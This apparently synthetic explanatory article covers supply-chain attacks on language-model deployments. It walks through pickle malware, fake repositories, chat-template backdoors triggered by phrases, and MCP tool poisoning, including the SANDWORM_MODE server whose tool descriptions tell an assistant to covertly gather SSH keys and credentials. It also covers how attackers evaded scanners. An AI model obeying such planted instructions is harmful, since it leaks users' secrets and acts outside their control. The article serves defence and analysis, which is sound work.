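# Supply-chain attacks on language models: poisoned weights, tampered LoRA adapters and compromised tool servers

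## The parts of a language model deployment and who can alter them

A supply-chain attack alters a component before the victim installs it, rather than targeting the running system through its inputs. Tampered packages and hijacked updates are familiar examples from other software. Language models lengthen the supply chain because few of the organisations that run a model trained it. They download its weights (the billions of numbers that a model learns in training) from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models. They often choose a copy that a third party has compressed. They may add a small file that specialises the model for their task, and connect the model to tools that other people wrote and sometimes run.

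Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, one of ten entries in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) list of risks for language model applications, describes models as binary black boxes and says that inspecting the file offers little assurance about what the model will do. OWASP also warns that published models carry no strong guarantee of origin. Users rely on the model card, the documentation beside the download, but it proves nothing about who made the file.

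### From download to first answer

A developer at a firm might download a model's base weights from Hugging Face to build an assistant that runs on the firm's own computers and answers questions about its invoices. The model's publisher can alter these weights, and so can anyone who takes over the publisher's account. An attacker without access to the account can register a similar name, or reuse the name of a popular model that its publisher has withdrawn; OWASP lists both methods. Weight poisoning means altering the weights, either by training the model further on chosen examples or by editing its parameters directly.

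At this point the developer probably checks the publisher's name, the model card and some benchmark scores. Hugging Face advises users to know the contributor and to look at commit signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to each change to a repository. Benchmark scores are weak protection. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker tunes a model to score well on safety benchmarks while keeping a few narrowly targeted triggers.

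If the full model does not fit on the firm's hardware, the developer takes a quantized copy, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision to save memory. Many such copies come as GGUF, a single-file format that holds the weights, the settings and usually a script for formatting conversations. Someone other than the model's creator often makes the copy, so OWASP lists conversion services as a point of attack, and researchers have shown how to hijack one. Users cannot check the copy against the original by comparing checksums, because quantization rounds the weights. They could repeat the conversion and compare the results, but that requires the large download and the memory that the copy was meant to avoid.

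Next comes an adapter that somebody else has trained on accounting documents. The usual form is the LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. The method leaves a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, as it is. Training adjusts only two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. The adapted matrix is

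W' = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, B holds 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A holds as many again. The adapter therefore stores 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W, about 0.8%. With a rank of 4, and with updates to only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that each new task requires for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

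A small adapter file can have a large effect. The product BA has the same shape as W, so adding it can change all 16.8 million entries, although only in patterns that 131,072 numbers can describe. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, so a rank that low may well be enough for a malicious adapter too.

Users can also merge an adapter by computing W' once, storing it and discarding A and B. Someone who downloads the merged model and has neither the adapter nor the original weights cannot separate the update from the rest. Both the adapter's author and whoever performs the merge can alter the result. OWASP points out that collaborative merging is popular on Hugging Face and can be used to get around reviews. Some serving software can also download an adapter and apply it to an already deployed model.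 Users would naturally check whether the adapter does its job on invoices, but a tampered adapter would also pass that check.

The developer turns these files into a running model with a loader, in this case Hugging Face's open-source library Transformers, which reads a configuration file describing the model's architecture. Some models also ship their own Python code, which the library is meant to run only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. In its security policy for the library, Hugging Face tells users to always verify this code first and to fix a revision, meaning one exact version of the repository, so that they don't receive later changes automatically. Siddiq and colleagues (2026), who studied custom loading code on five model-sharing platforms, call running such code when it is untrusted a critical security concern.

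The setting has not always worked. An advisory in GitLab's database describes a flaw, fixed in version 5.3.0, that let an ordinary loading call fetch and run an attacker's code regardless of the setting. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, found that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could write an attacker's Python files to disk before asking for consent. So a model's publisher can influence what runs on the firm's machine through a configuration file that looks like plain data.

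The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small script that turns the list of messages into the single continuous text the model reads, with markers to show whose turn it is. It is distributed with the model's configuration or inside the GGUF file, so whoever made the quantized copy could also have edited it. The script runs at every exchange and can contain conditions. For instance, it can add a sentence only when the user's message includes a certain word, and so imitate a backdoor without any change to the weights. The developer sees the question and the answer, but normally not the text the script assembled.

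### How the model gets its tools

Finally, the developer connects the assistant to a tool server, a program that can search the invoice database, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this open protocol in late 2024. As of July 2026, its main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application that the user sees, and it creates a client for each server to maintain the connection. The protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how they exchange messages. The client sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema of the parameters, which can also contain descriptions. The host combines the entries from all connected servers into one registry and adds it to the model's context, the text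 that the model processes before it answers. When a user asks what the firm paid a supplier in March, the model produces a call that names a tool and its arguments. The host intercepts the call, sends it to the right server as a tools/call request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then uses to write its reply.

Tool descriptions reach the model before it calls any tool, and tool poisoning exploits this. The attacker places hostile instructions in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions, and the model may follow them as though they explained how to use the tool. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such attacks in which the poisoned tool never has to run, because its description directs the model to misuse a different, legitimate tool.

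A server's developer can change its tool descriptions, as can anyone who gains control of its package or the machine it runs on. The operator of a remote server can change them at any moment. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs them, allows the list of tools to change over time. Clients are notified of changes only if they have subscribed, and delivery is not guaranteed. The descriptions a developer reads and approves when installing a server may therefore be different a week later. A remote tool is in effect reinstalled each time the client fetches the list, so a malicious change to its description counts as a supply-chain attack even though the user has installed nothing new.

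A tool's name does not reliably identify the server that provides it. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients add a prefix to tell them apart. Server names may not be unique either.

The main check on the user's side is a confirmation prompt. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. Yet *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, reports that human approval is the primary and often the only line of defence. Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because an operator could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Most clients treat every installed server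 as trusted, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a post on these labels.

According to the same post, the danger of a tool can depend on what else the session allows, so inspecting the tool alone would not reveal it. A tool that searches email becomes dangerous when the session also exposes the model to text from strangers and gives it a way to send data out. The developer and writer Simon Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta.

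### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is code that runs on the host machine when someone loads a file. The standard example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, it is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call functions, so loading the file can start a program with all the user's permissions. Custom model code can do the same, and so can a local tool server, which is a program on the user's machine.

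Defences against malicious code in weight files are comparatively mature. The safetensors format stores numbers and no executable code. For pickle files, Hugging Face lists the functions that a file imports, and Fickling, which the security firm Trail of Bits describes in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), blocks any import outside an approved list. Scanning can still produce false alarms and missed threats. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the best one can do for existing PyTorch files is flag those that look suspicious.

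A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The trigger is the word, phrase or circumstance that activates it. For example, a backdoored invoice assistant might answer every question correctly except those that mention one supplier. Base weights, quantized copies and adapters can all carry backdoors. The safetensors format does not protect against them, because the harmful behaviour is encoded in the numbers that the format is designed to store.

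The remaining harm is hostile text, which requires neither malicious code nor altered weights. It reaches the model through a chat template or a tool description, and it works because models follow instructions in their context and cannot reliably identify who wrote them. Such attacks overlap with prompt injection, which OWASP defines as user prompts changing a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Wang and colleagues use "indirect prompt injection" for cases where the malicious instruction comes from an outside resource that the model processes, not from the user.

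Wang and colleagues class tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection. It is also a supply-chain attack, because the hostile text arrives inside an installed component. Some attacks belong to only one of these categories, such as poisoned weights (supply chain) or a web page with hidden instructions that the assistant reads during a search (prompt injection). A prompt injection test that places hostile text only in the results of tool calls will miss tool poisoning, because it doesn't examine the tool's description.

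### Measures and evidence

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered or attacked trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs, and by the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a researcher plants a backdoor in the invoice assistant and asks 200 questions that contain the trigger. The planted behaviour appears in 144 answers, and 20 answers are too garbled to use. The attack success rate is 72% if she divides by all 200 answers, but 80% if she divides by only the 180 valid ones, as Wang and colleagues do in their benchmark, so anyone comparing studies has to check the denominator first. She then asks 1,000 ordinary questions. The untouched model gets 900 right and the altered one 895, so clean accuracy has fallen from 90% to 89.5%, a drop no user would notice.

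Detectors need other measures, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose a detector gives each adapter a suspicion score. In a trial, three poisoned adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the detector flags every score above 0.35, it catches all three poisoned adapters but also flags one clean one, so its false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses the poisoned adapter that scored 0.4.

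AUC summarizes this trade-off as the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here, the poisoned adapter scores higher in 14 of the 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.93.

Detectors for backdoored adapters may be less useful in practice than their accuracy suggests. If 10 of the 10,000 adapters on a hub carry a backdoor, a detector that finds all 10 with a false positive rate of 5% will also flag about 500 clean ones, so only about one in fifty flagged adapters will have a backdoor.

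Different kinds of evidence about these attacks support different conclusions. A documented field case proves that someone used a method against real targets, but it cannot show how often this happens because unnoticed attacks go unrecorded. Scans of a whole hub count files that match the scanner's rules, and some of those files are harmless. A controlled experiment proves that an attack is feasible with a given model, trigger and amount of access, but not that anyone has tried it outside a laboratory. Researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors that researchers made, so the results may not apply to backdoors made by attackers.

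The record of field cases is also likely to be uneven across the three harms. Malicious code has to do something on the host, such as open a connection or read a password file, and an investigator can find the traces. Anyone who looks can at least read a hostile tool description. A backdoor in the weights does not have to do anything until its trigger appears, so a shortage of field cases is poor evidence that such backdoors are rare.

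## Malicious model files found on public hubs

Attackers have four ways to reach people who download models: code inside pickle files, scripts shipped with the weights, flaws in the loading software, and hidden instructions in chat templates. Investigators have caught real uploads that used pickle files, scripts and templates. Researchers have also documented loader flaws, but none of the attacks described below depended on one.

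### Code inside pickle files

A pickle file can run code as soon as a user loads it. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. Hugging Face had detected none of them. According to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), a repost of Ars Technica coverage, most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users.

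In February 2025 another security firm, ReversingLabs, described two models that had evaded Hugging Face's scanners, and named the technique nullifAI. PyTorch normally packs its pickle data into a ZIP archive. *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Exploit Broken Pickle Format* explains that the uploader used the 7z format instead, which avoided detection by Picklescan, the tool that searches pickle files for dangerous instructions. Picklescan apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle, according to heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*, and two other scanners, from Protect AI and ClamAV, found no problem.

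The pickle data were also broken. Picklescan stopped with an error, but Python runs a pickle's instructions one at a time without first checking the whole pickle, so any malicious instruction placed before the damage has already run by the time loading fails. Picklescan's maintainers have since fixed the tool. The model that heise online describes looked like a proof of concept, so the case is good evidence that an uploader could evade the scanners but weak evidence that anyone had been attacking users this way.

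The scanners also failed to flag a cruder file a year later. In March 2026 somebody uploaded a supposed copy of Qwen2, a language model, that contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, an account on a personal page (2026), reports that the file stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner had either reported no issue or was still waiting to run. Checking the file's size would have exposed the fake, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

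The safetensors format removes this danger. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the safetensors loader also accepts a file only if the declared tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) fill it exactly. This prevents anyone from appending a program to the end of the file. GGUF has no such rule, and an attacker exploited the gap in November 2026. Safetensors does not secure the other files in a repository, which may include a script or a chat template.

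### Scripts that ship beside the weights

An attacker who can persuade users to run a script does not need to hide anything in the weights. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. By 7 May an account called Open-OSS had a repository with the same name. HiddenLayer (2026) reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* that the repository's creator had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a Python script that installed a password stealer on Windows machines.

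The repository's instructions told users to download everything and run the script, supposedly to set up software the model needed. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and the command downloaded another script. This second script asked Windows for elevated rights, told the built-in antivirus program to ignore certain files and installed the stealer. The stealer took screenshots and collected data from browsers, Discord and cryptocurrency wallets.

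Because the command was hosted on an outside site, the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository. Even a user who had pinned an exact revision could have received different malware on different days. A scanner that examined only the weights would have missed the attack.

The fake repository topped Hugging Face's trending list before the site disabled it. The Hacker News lists six more repositories with a similar script. Five had GGUF in their names, suggesting they offered models ready to run on a home computer.

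Other criminals have spread malware through Hugging Face without using a model or altering any other component of a language model deployment. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app that downloaded its malicious part from a Hugging Face repository. In November 2026 JFrog found at least 3,501 Spaces, pages that normally host model demonstrations, that directed people looking for Roblox cheats to a password stealer. The attackers also set up at least 201 model repositories, but TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that some of these held spoofed pages and others were empty.

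### Flaws in the loading software

Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning models, had a problem similar to the Transformers flaws that undermined the trust_remote_code setting. Fogel's *Trust Disabled, Code Executed* (October 2026) concerns arbitrary code execution in Unsloth's model loader.

Chat templates have also allowed model files to run malicious code. They are written in Jinja2, a small templating language, and the software that runs the model has to execute them. Versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72 did so with so few restrictions that a malicious template could run Python code when a user loaded a GGUF file. JFrog calls this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, the only publicly known case of its kind, and adds that the same file cannot run code in later versions or in other GGUF software such as Ollama. Düzgün notes that runtimes written in C++ use a restricted template engine that doesn't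 rely on Python.

A malicious model file can take over one computer and do nothing on another, depending on the software that opens it. A user can remove the danger by updating the loader, even if the file stays on the hub. A scanner that flags the file cannot detect which loader version the user runs.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

Attackers can also use the template to add a hidden instruction whenever a user's message contains a trigger, without attacking the loader. The security firm Pillar Security described this method in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. The attacker edits the template inside a legitimate GGUF file and uploads the file again. The firm also found that an attacker could make the hub display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one.

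In June 2025, Pillar Security reported the method to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally. According to Pillar Security (2025), the responses indicated that neither company considered the method a vulnerability in its platform, which left users to vet their own models. That view has some merit, because templates are meant to change the model's input and no software malfunctions. But users who try to vet a model may inspect the wrong template.

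The original demonstration used a single model. Pillar Security then worked with Fujitsu Research of Europe to test how widely the method applied, and *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports the results. The researchers gave poisoned templates to eighteen open models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Each template contained instructions either to give wrong but believable answers or to include a web address the attacker had chosen. The team ran about 72,000 queries, with and without the trigger phrases, and repeated the main tests on four inference engines (programs that run a model and return its answers), namely llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang.

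When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, the researchers could measure no difference between these models and untouched ones. Results varied by less than 5% between engines. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model answered that he was to enter the priesthood, while the model with the poisoned template gave the plausible but false answer that he was to become a doctor.

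Fogel gives a success rate above 90% for the planted web addresses. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), puts it above 80%, which is the safer figure to use. The paper also covers agents, which are models that act by calling tools. Across 3,868 test episodes from two benchmarks, poisoned templates redirected the agents' tool use, and none of the benchmarks' injection defences stopped them.

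A template can place its instruction in the system message, which models are trained to treat as authoritative. Fogel observed that models with high scores on instruction-following benchmarks also had high attack success rates. If that pattern holds, models that follow instructions better will be easier to attack in this way. *BadTemplate* (2026) applies the same idea to classification. The template adds a backdoor instruction to the system prompt, and the attacker again does no training.

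The poisoned files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face, including those from outside security vendors, though anyone who opens a template can read it. Fogel advises organisations to compare the template in a GGUF file with the original provider's version before using the file. By Fogel's count, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models as of January 2026, but only about 2,600 of them included distinct templates, which a small team could read by hand. Pillar Security has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that flags poisoned templates, but it has published the research code, so others can check the results.

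Fogel left open how many tampered templates were already in circulation.

### The poisoned models of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan covered 572,184 chat templates, which Düzgün examined without running them. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By 27 November, they had 2,428 downloads in total.

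Three of the five came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their template checked the user's message for the words "What is", which almost any user would eventually type. When it found them, it added a false system instruction telling an agent to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the user had given the agent access to PowerShell, the Windows command line. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

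The other account, Mir2k, used a two-stage method. The header of a GGUF file records where each tensor begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the header and the tensors and ignore anything after the last tensor. Mir2k put a Windows program there. The model loaded and answered normally, and the hidden program stayed inactive because nothing started it.

Mir2k replaced the model's original, harmless template with one instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the program hidden in the model file and start it. The program could then read passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Loading the model alone did not extract or start the program, according to the German site KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen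 auf Hugging Face* (2026).

Splitting the attack in two made it harder to spot, because anyone who reviewed the template before the change would have found nothing wrong with it. Mir2k also made the hidden program harder to detect. In one model, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise a program. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

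ThreatRoundup says that Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November, while KIberblick says that the files went up on 22 and 24 November. Both can be right if Mir2k filled one repository two days after creating it. They agree that the templates changed on 26 November. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, says that the files were entirely clean at first. Düzgün's own post contradicts this, saying that Mir2k uploaded the malware first and added the instruction to run it to the template days later. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model on 25 November therefore has the malware on disk without the instruction that would start it.

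ThreatRoundup also reports that Mir2k replaced the templates twice on 26 November. The first version looked for the model file in one fixed folder and the second searched the user's whole profile, so the attacker was probably still fixing the command when Düzgün ran the scan. If Düzgün had checked only the templates a day earlier, both models would have passed. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, presumably for later use.

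Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, KIberblick found that Ollama's model library still offered a copy of the timdedid model, with 173 downloads, and confirmed from the checksum that it was the same file. Neither site can remove copies on users' machines.

Both parts of the Mir2k method had precedents. Researchers had already poisoned templates, and a 2021 project called EvilModel had hidden malware inside a model file. But Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining an appended program with a template that was armed later.

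### Why the scans disagree

Several others have tried to count dangerous files on Hugging Face, with results ranging from none to tens of thousands of models. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, used tools from the data-analysis company Splunk to examine the templates of GGUF models. *Canary*, an unsigned and undated page, presents another audit of GGUF templates. The Next Web (2026) reported totals from the scans that the security firm Protect AI runs in partnership with Hugging Face.

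| Scan | Models examined | What the scanner counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson (data from January 2026) | about 156,000 GGUF models | templates with concealed instructions | none |
| Düzgün (November 2026) | 3,273,389 repositories | hostile templates and hidden programs in GGUF files | 5 models |
| *Canary* (undated) | 185,000 GGUF models | templates that hijack the model's behaviour | 24 templates |
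| Protect AI (reported May 2026) | over 4 million models | "unsafe or suspicious" issues | about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models |

Protect AI flagged about 1.3% of the models it examined. Düzgün found one malicious model for every 650,000 repositories, a rate more than 8,000 times lower. Most of that gap comes from what each counted. A scanner that looks for unsafe features will flag a pickle file that calls an unusual function, even if its author meant no harm. Düzgün counted only files built to attack users. Protect AI's figure of 352,000 counts issues, and the 51,700 flagged models had nearly seven each. Those models are only candidates for inspection, so neither figure is a count of malicious models.

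The unit of counting affects small totals too. Düzgün's five models contained three different files, because the timdedid models were identical, and they came from two attackers. JFrog's 2024 count of 100 uploads would fall to a handful if harmless proofs of concept were not counted as malicious.

Hodgkinson called a template "concerning" if it differed significantly from the one that the repository showed to users, especially if it added undisclosed instructions. Removing duplicates reduced the data from about 156,000 files to roughly 1,200 distinct records and then to about 50 templates worth reading. Some differed from the advertised version, but the differences were stylistic or structural, or met the needs of other software. Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was plausible but that nobody was yet exploiting it.

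That conclusion is consistent with Düzgün's five models. Hodgkinson's data came from January, ten months before the Mir2k uploads. To save time, Hodgkinson also downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is stored. This method could reveal a poisoned template but would always miss a program at the end of a multi-gigabyte file.

*Canary* claims 24 malicious templates and no false positives in a collection not much larger than Hodgkinson's. Either the malicious templates were uploaded later or the two used different definitions. The page has no author or date, so it is a poor basis for deciding which.

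Düzgün's total of five covers one family of attacks on one day, so it is a low estimate of the malicious repositories on Hugging Face. The tool published with the post, gguf-radar, checks templates and hidden bytes. Detecting an ordinary-looking repository with a hostile installation script, like the fake Privacy Filter, would require a different check.

### What download figures show

The fake Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer's first report called the downloads "likely artificially inflated", and the wording was stronger in Infosecurity Magazine's later article, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, which used "almost certainly".

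Attackers have good reason to inflate such numbers. A high count helps a repository onto the trending list, where more people see it, and many users take popularity as a sign that others have found the model safe. Inflating the count is also easy, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so one person can raise it with a program that fetches the same file repeatedly. In the Roblox campaign, the attackers inflated star counts on GitHub, where their accounts gave one another some 340,000 stars, roughly 200 for each repository.

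Nobody has suggested that Mir2k or timdedid inflated their much smaller download totals. Düzgün reported 2,428 downloads, including 1,946 of the two Mir2k models. The headline of the post gives this as more than 2,400 victims, although Düzgün warns in the text that downloads are not people. To become a victim, a user had to obtain the file after Mir2k made the template malicious, run the model on Windows, copy a strange line from its answer and execute it. According to KIberblick, nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. 黃 reports that the total had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models, but some of the extra downloads may have come from researchers who wanted a sample, since Düzgün's post was already public.

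### Whether attackers have poisoned the weights

None of the attacks described here involved deliberately backdoored parameters, though news coverage can suggest otherwise. The Next Web, for example, writes that JFrog and ReversingLabs found models containing hidden backdoors. In JFrog's case, the "backdoor" was code that gave an outsider access to the user's computer and was unrelated to the model's own behaviour.

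In the November 2026 cases, the malicious parts were separate from the weights. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean GGUF file by removing the hidden program and the hostile template, leaving the uploaded weights unchanged. It does not show that those weights match the original developer's release. They probably did not, because all five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. A user who wants such a model has already accepted a stranger's changes to the weights, and would have trouble telling an advertised change from a secret one.

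EvilModel is a borderline case because it hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights but did not teach the model any new behaviour. It was also a laboratory study.

The scans cannot show whether public hubs host models with poisoned weights. Hodgkinson excluded threats to the weights, and neither a template check nor a search for appended programs would reveal a backdoor made of ordinary-looking numbers. The known attackers also had little reason to use one. They wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, so they needed to run a program on the victim's machine, and a script or a template was an easy way to do that. Poisoned weights would better suit someone who wanted a model to give false answers about a particular company or to write insecure code for a particular customer.

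## Tool servers and packages compromised in use

Like Mir2k on Hugging Face, attackers who target tool servers and agent software have mostly wanted to run a program on somebody else's computer. Of the cases below, only the SANDWORM_MODE worm of February 2026 put hostile tool descriptions on users' machines. An attacker may also have used hostile text against the makers of Cline, a coding agent, to steal a publishing credential. The other attacks relied on ordinary code and would have worked without a language model.

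A scanner that reads tool descriptions won't detect malicious code in the server behind them, and most malware scanners don't check for malicious instructions written in English. Reports of compromised tool servers and packages tend to give download counts or estimates rather than the number of victims.

### Impostor servers

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email, and its tool server lets an assistant send messages through it. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The package had the same name as Postmark's own project on GitHub. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm.

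The early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of outgoing emails to an address the developer controlled. Each copy included the full text and any attachments, so it could expose password resets, invoices or internal memos. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code of version 1.0.18, where the line appears in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the one for emails built from templates. The common claim that the server copied every email is therefore a little too broad.

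The security firm Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept forwarding email until users removed them.

Snyk dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, so the package was harmless for about two days. That makes the case less dramatic than Koi's account, in which developers came to rely on the tool over fifteen good versions before its author betrayed them. Still, two days would be enough to fool someone who reviews a package once and accepts every later update. Koi also warns about a server that steals email for months. That could happen, but it did not happen here, as the package was gone from npm by 25 September.

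Nobody has published a confirmed number of victims. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that 20% were in active use. It also guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. The calculation counts each active download as a separate organisation, and Koi calls the result a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total.

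Snyk calls this a code backdoor and distinguishes it from attacks that use prompts. The published code supports this, because the server added the extra address after the model had chosen the recipient, subject and text. A confirmation prompt that displayed the model's arguments would not have shown that address. The server's reply contained only a message number, the recipient and the subject, so it gave the model no evidence of the extra address either.

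Other impostors have been malicious from the start. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two servers on GitHub that supposedly let an assistant check the user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), users who followed the instructions added the server to the settings of Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the assistant started the server, a background process began to fetch malware. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the download began after about 18 seconds.

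The malware included a stealer called Beretta and a clipboard hijacker, which typically replaces a copied wallet address with the attacker's. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports that both ran before the first tool call, so refusing every call would not have stopped them from running.

The hijacker's 23 wallets had taken in about $49,900 since February. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured loss, but it doesn't isolate losses from fake tool servers. Apiiro linked 36 live repositories to the same operation, and some of the money may have come from people who had never used a tool server.

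### A server planted by other malware

In February 2026, the security firm Socket found a worm on npm and named it SANDWORM_MODE. The Hacker News lists at least 19 malicious packages from two publisher accounts. Many had names that a developer might type by mistake, such as "claud-code" and "suport-color".

The worm worked in two stages. The first collected passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency keys. The second, which began after a random delay of 48 to 96 hours, could use stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. Raj (2026) explains in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security firm Endor Labs, that automated test environments usually run a suspicious program for 30 to 120 seconds, so only the first stage would run during a test.

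It also contained a module called McpInject, which worked as follows:

1. It wrote a small tool server to a hidden folder on the victim's computer.
2. It looked for the settings files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf.
3. It added the new server to each file it found, beside any servers that the user had chosen.

CrowdStrike's later analysis, *Denying the Worm*, adds that the worm generated a random name for the server, so searching the settings for one known name would not reliably find it.

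The server used tool poisoning. It offered three tools that looked harmless, but each description ended with instructions for the assistant to read the user's SSH keys (which give access to other computers), cloud credentials, npm tokens and files of environment secrets. The assistant was then to pass all of this to the server in a parameter called "context", without telling the user.

Raj points out that the attacker wrote the text carefully. It presents reading secrets as a preparation step for the tool, which gives the assistant a plausible reason to comply. It also lists exact file locations, and Raj thinks assistants are more likely to follow specific instructions than a vague request.

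The server saved whatever it received in a local file, but Raj found no code in either stage that sent the file to the attacker. In the samples Raj analysed, it seems that even an assistant that followed every instruction would not have delivered the secrets by this route. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attacker may have planned to collect the files later. Other parts of the worm did send out stolen data, either through private GitHub repositories created with the victim's credentials or hidden in DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find websites.

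The worm was already running with the user's permissions and could have opened the same files without the assistant, but Raj suggests that a trusted assistant's activity blends in with normal development work. The server would also remain if the user only uninstalled the package that installed it, because its entry stays in the assistant's settings.

The case shows that an attacker has distributed tool poisoning outside a laboratory, but not that any assistant followed the poisoned instructions. Raj calls the campaign active exploitation but identifies no victims, and neither Raj nor The Hacker News says how many people downloaded the packages.

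Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication because each contained a large block of heavily obfuscated code and one author had published several packages with look-alike names in quick succession. These reasons were unrelated to tool descriptions, and hostile text in an otherwise clean server would not have triggered the warnings.

### A client exposed to hostile servers

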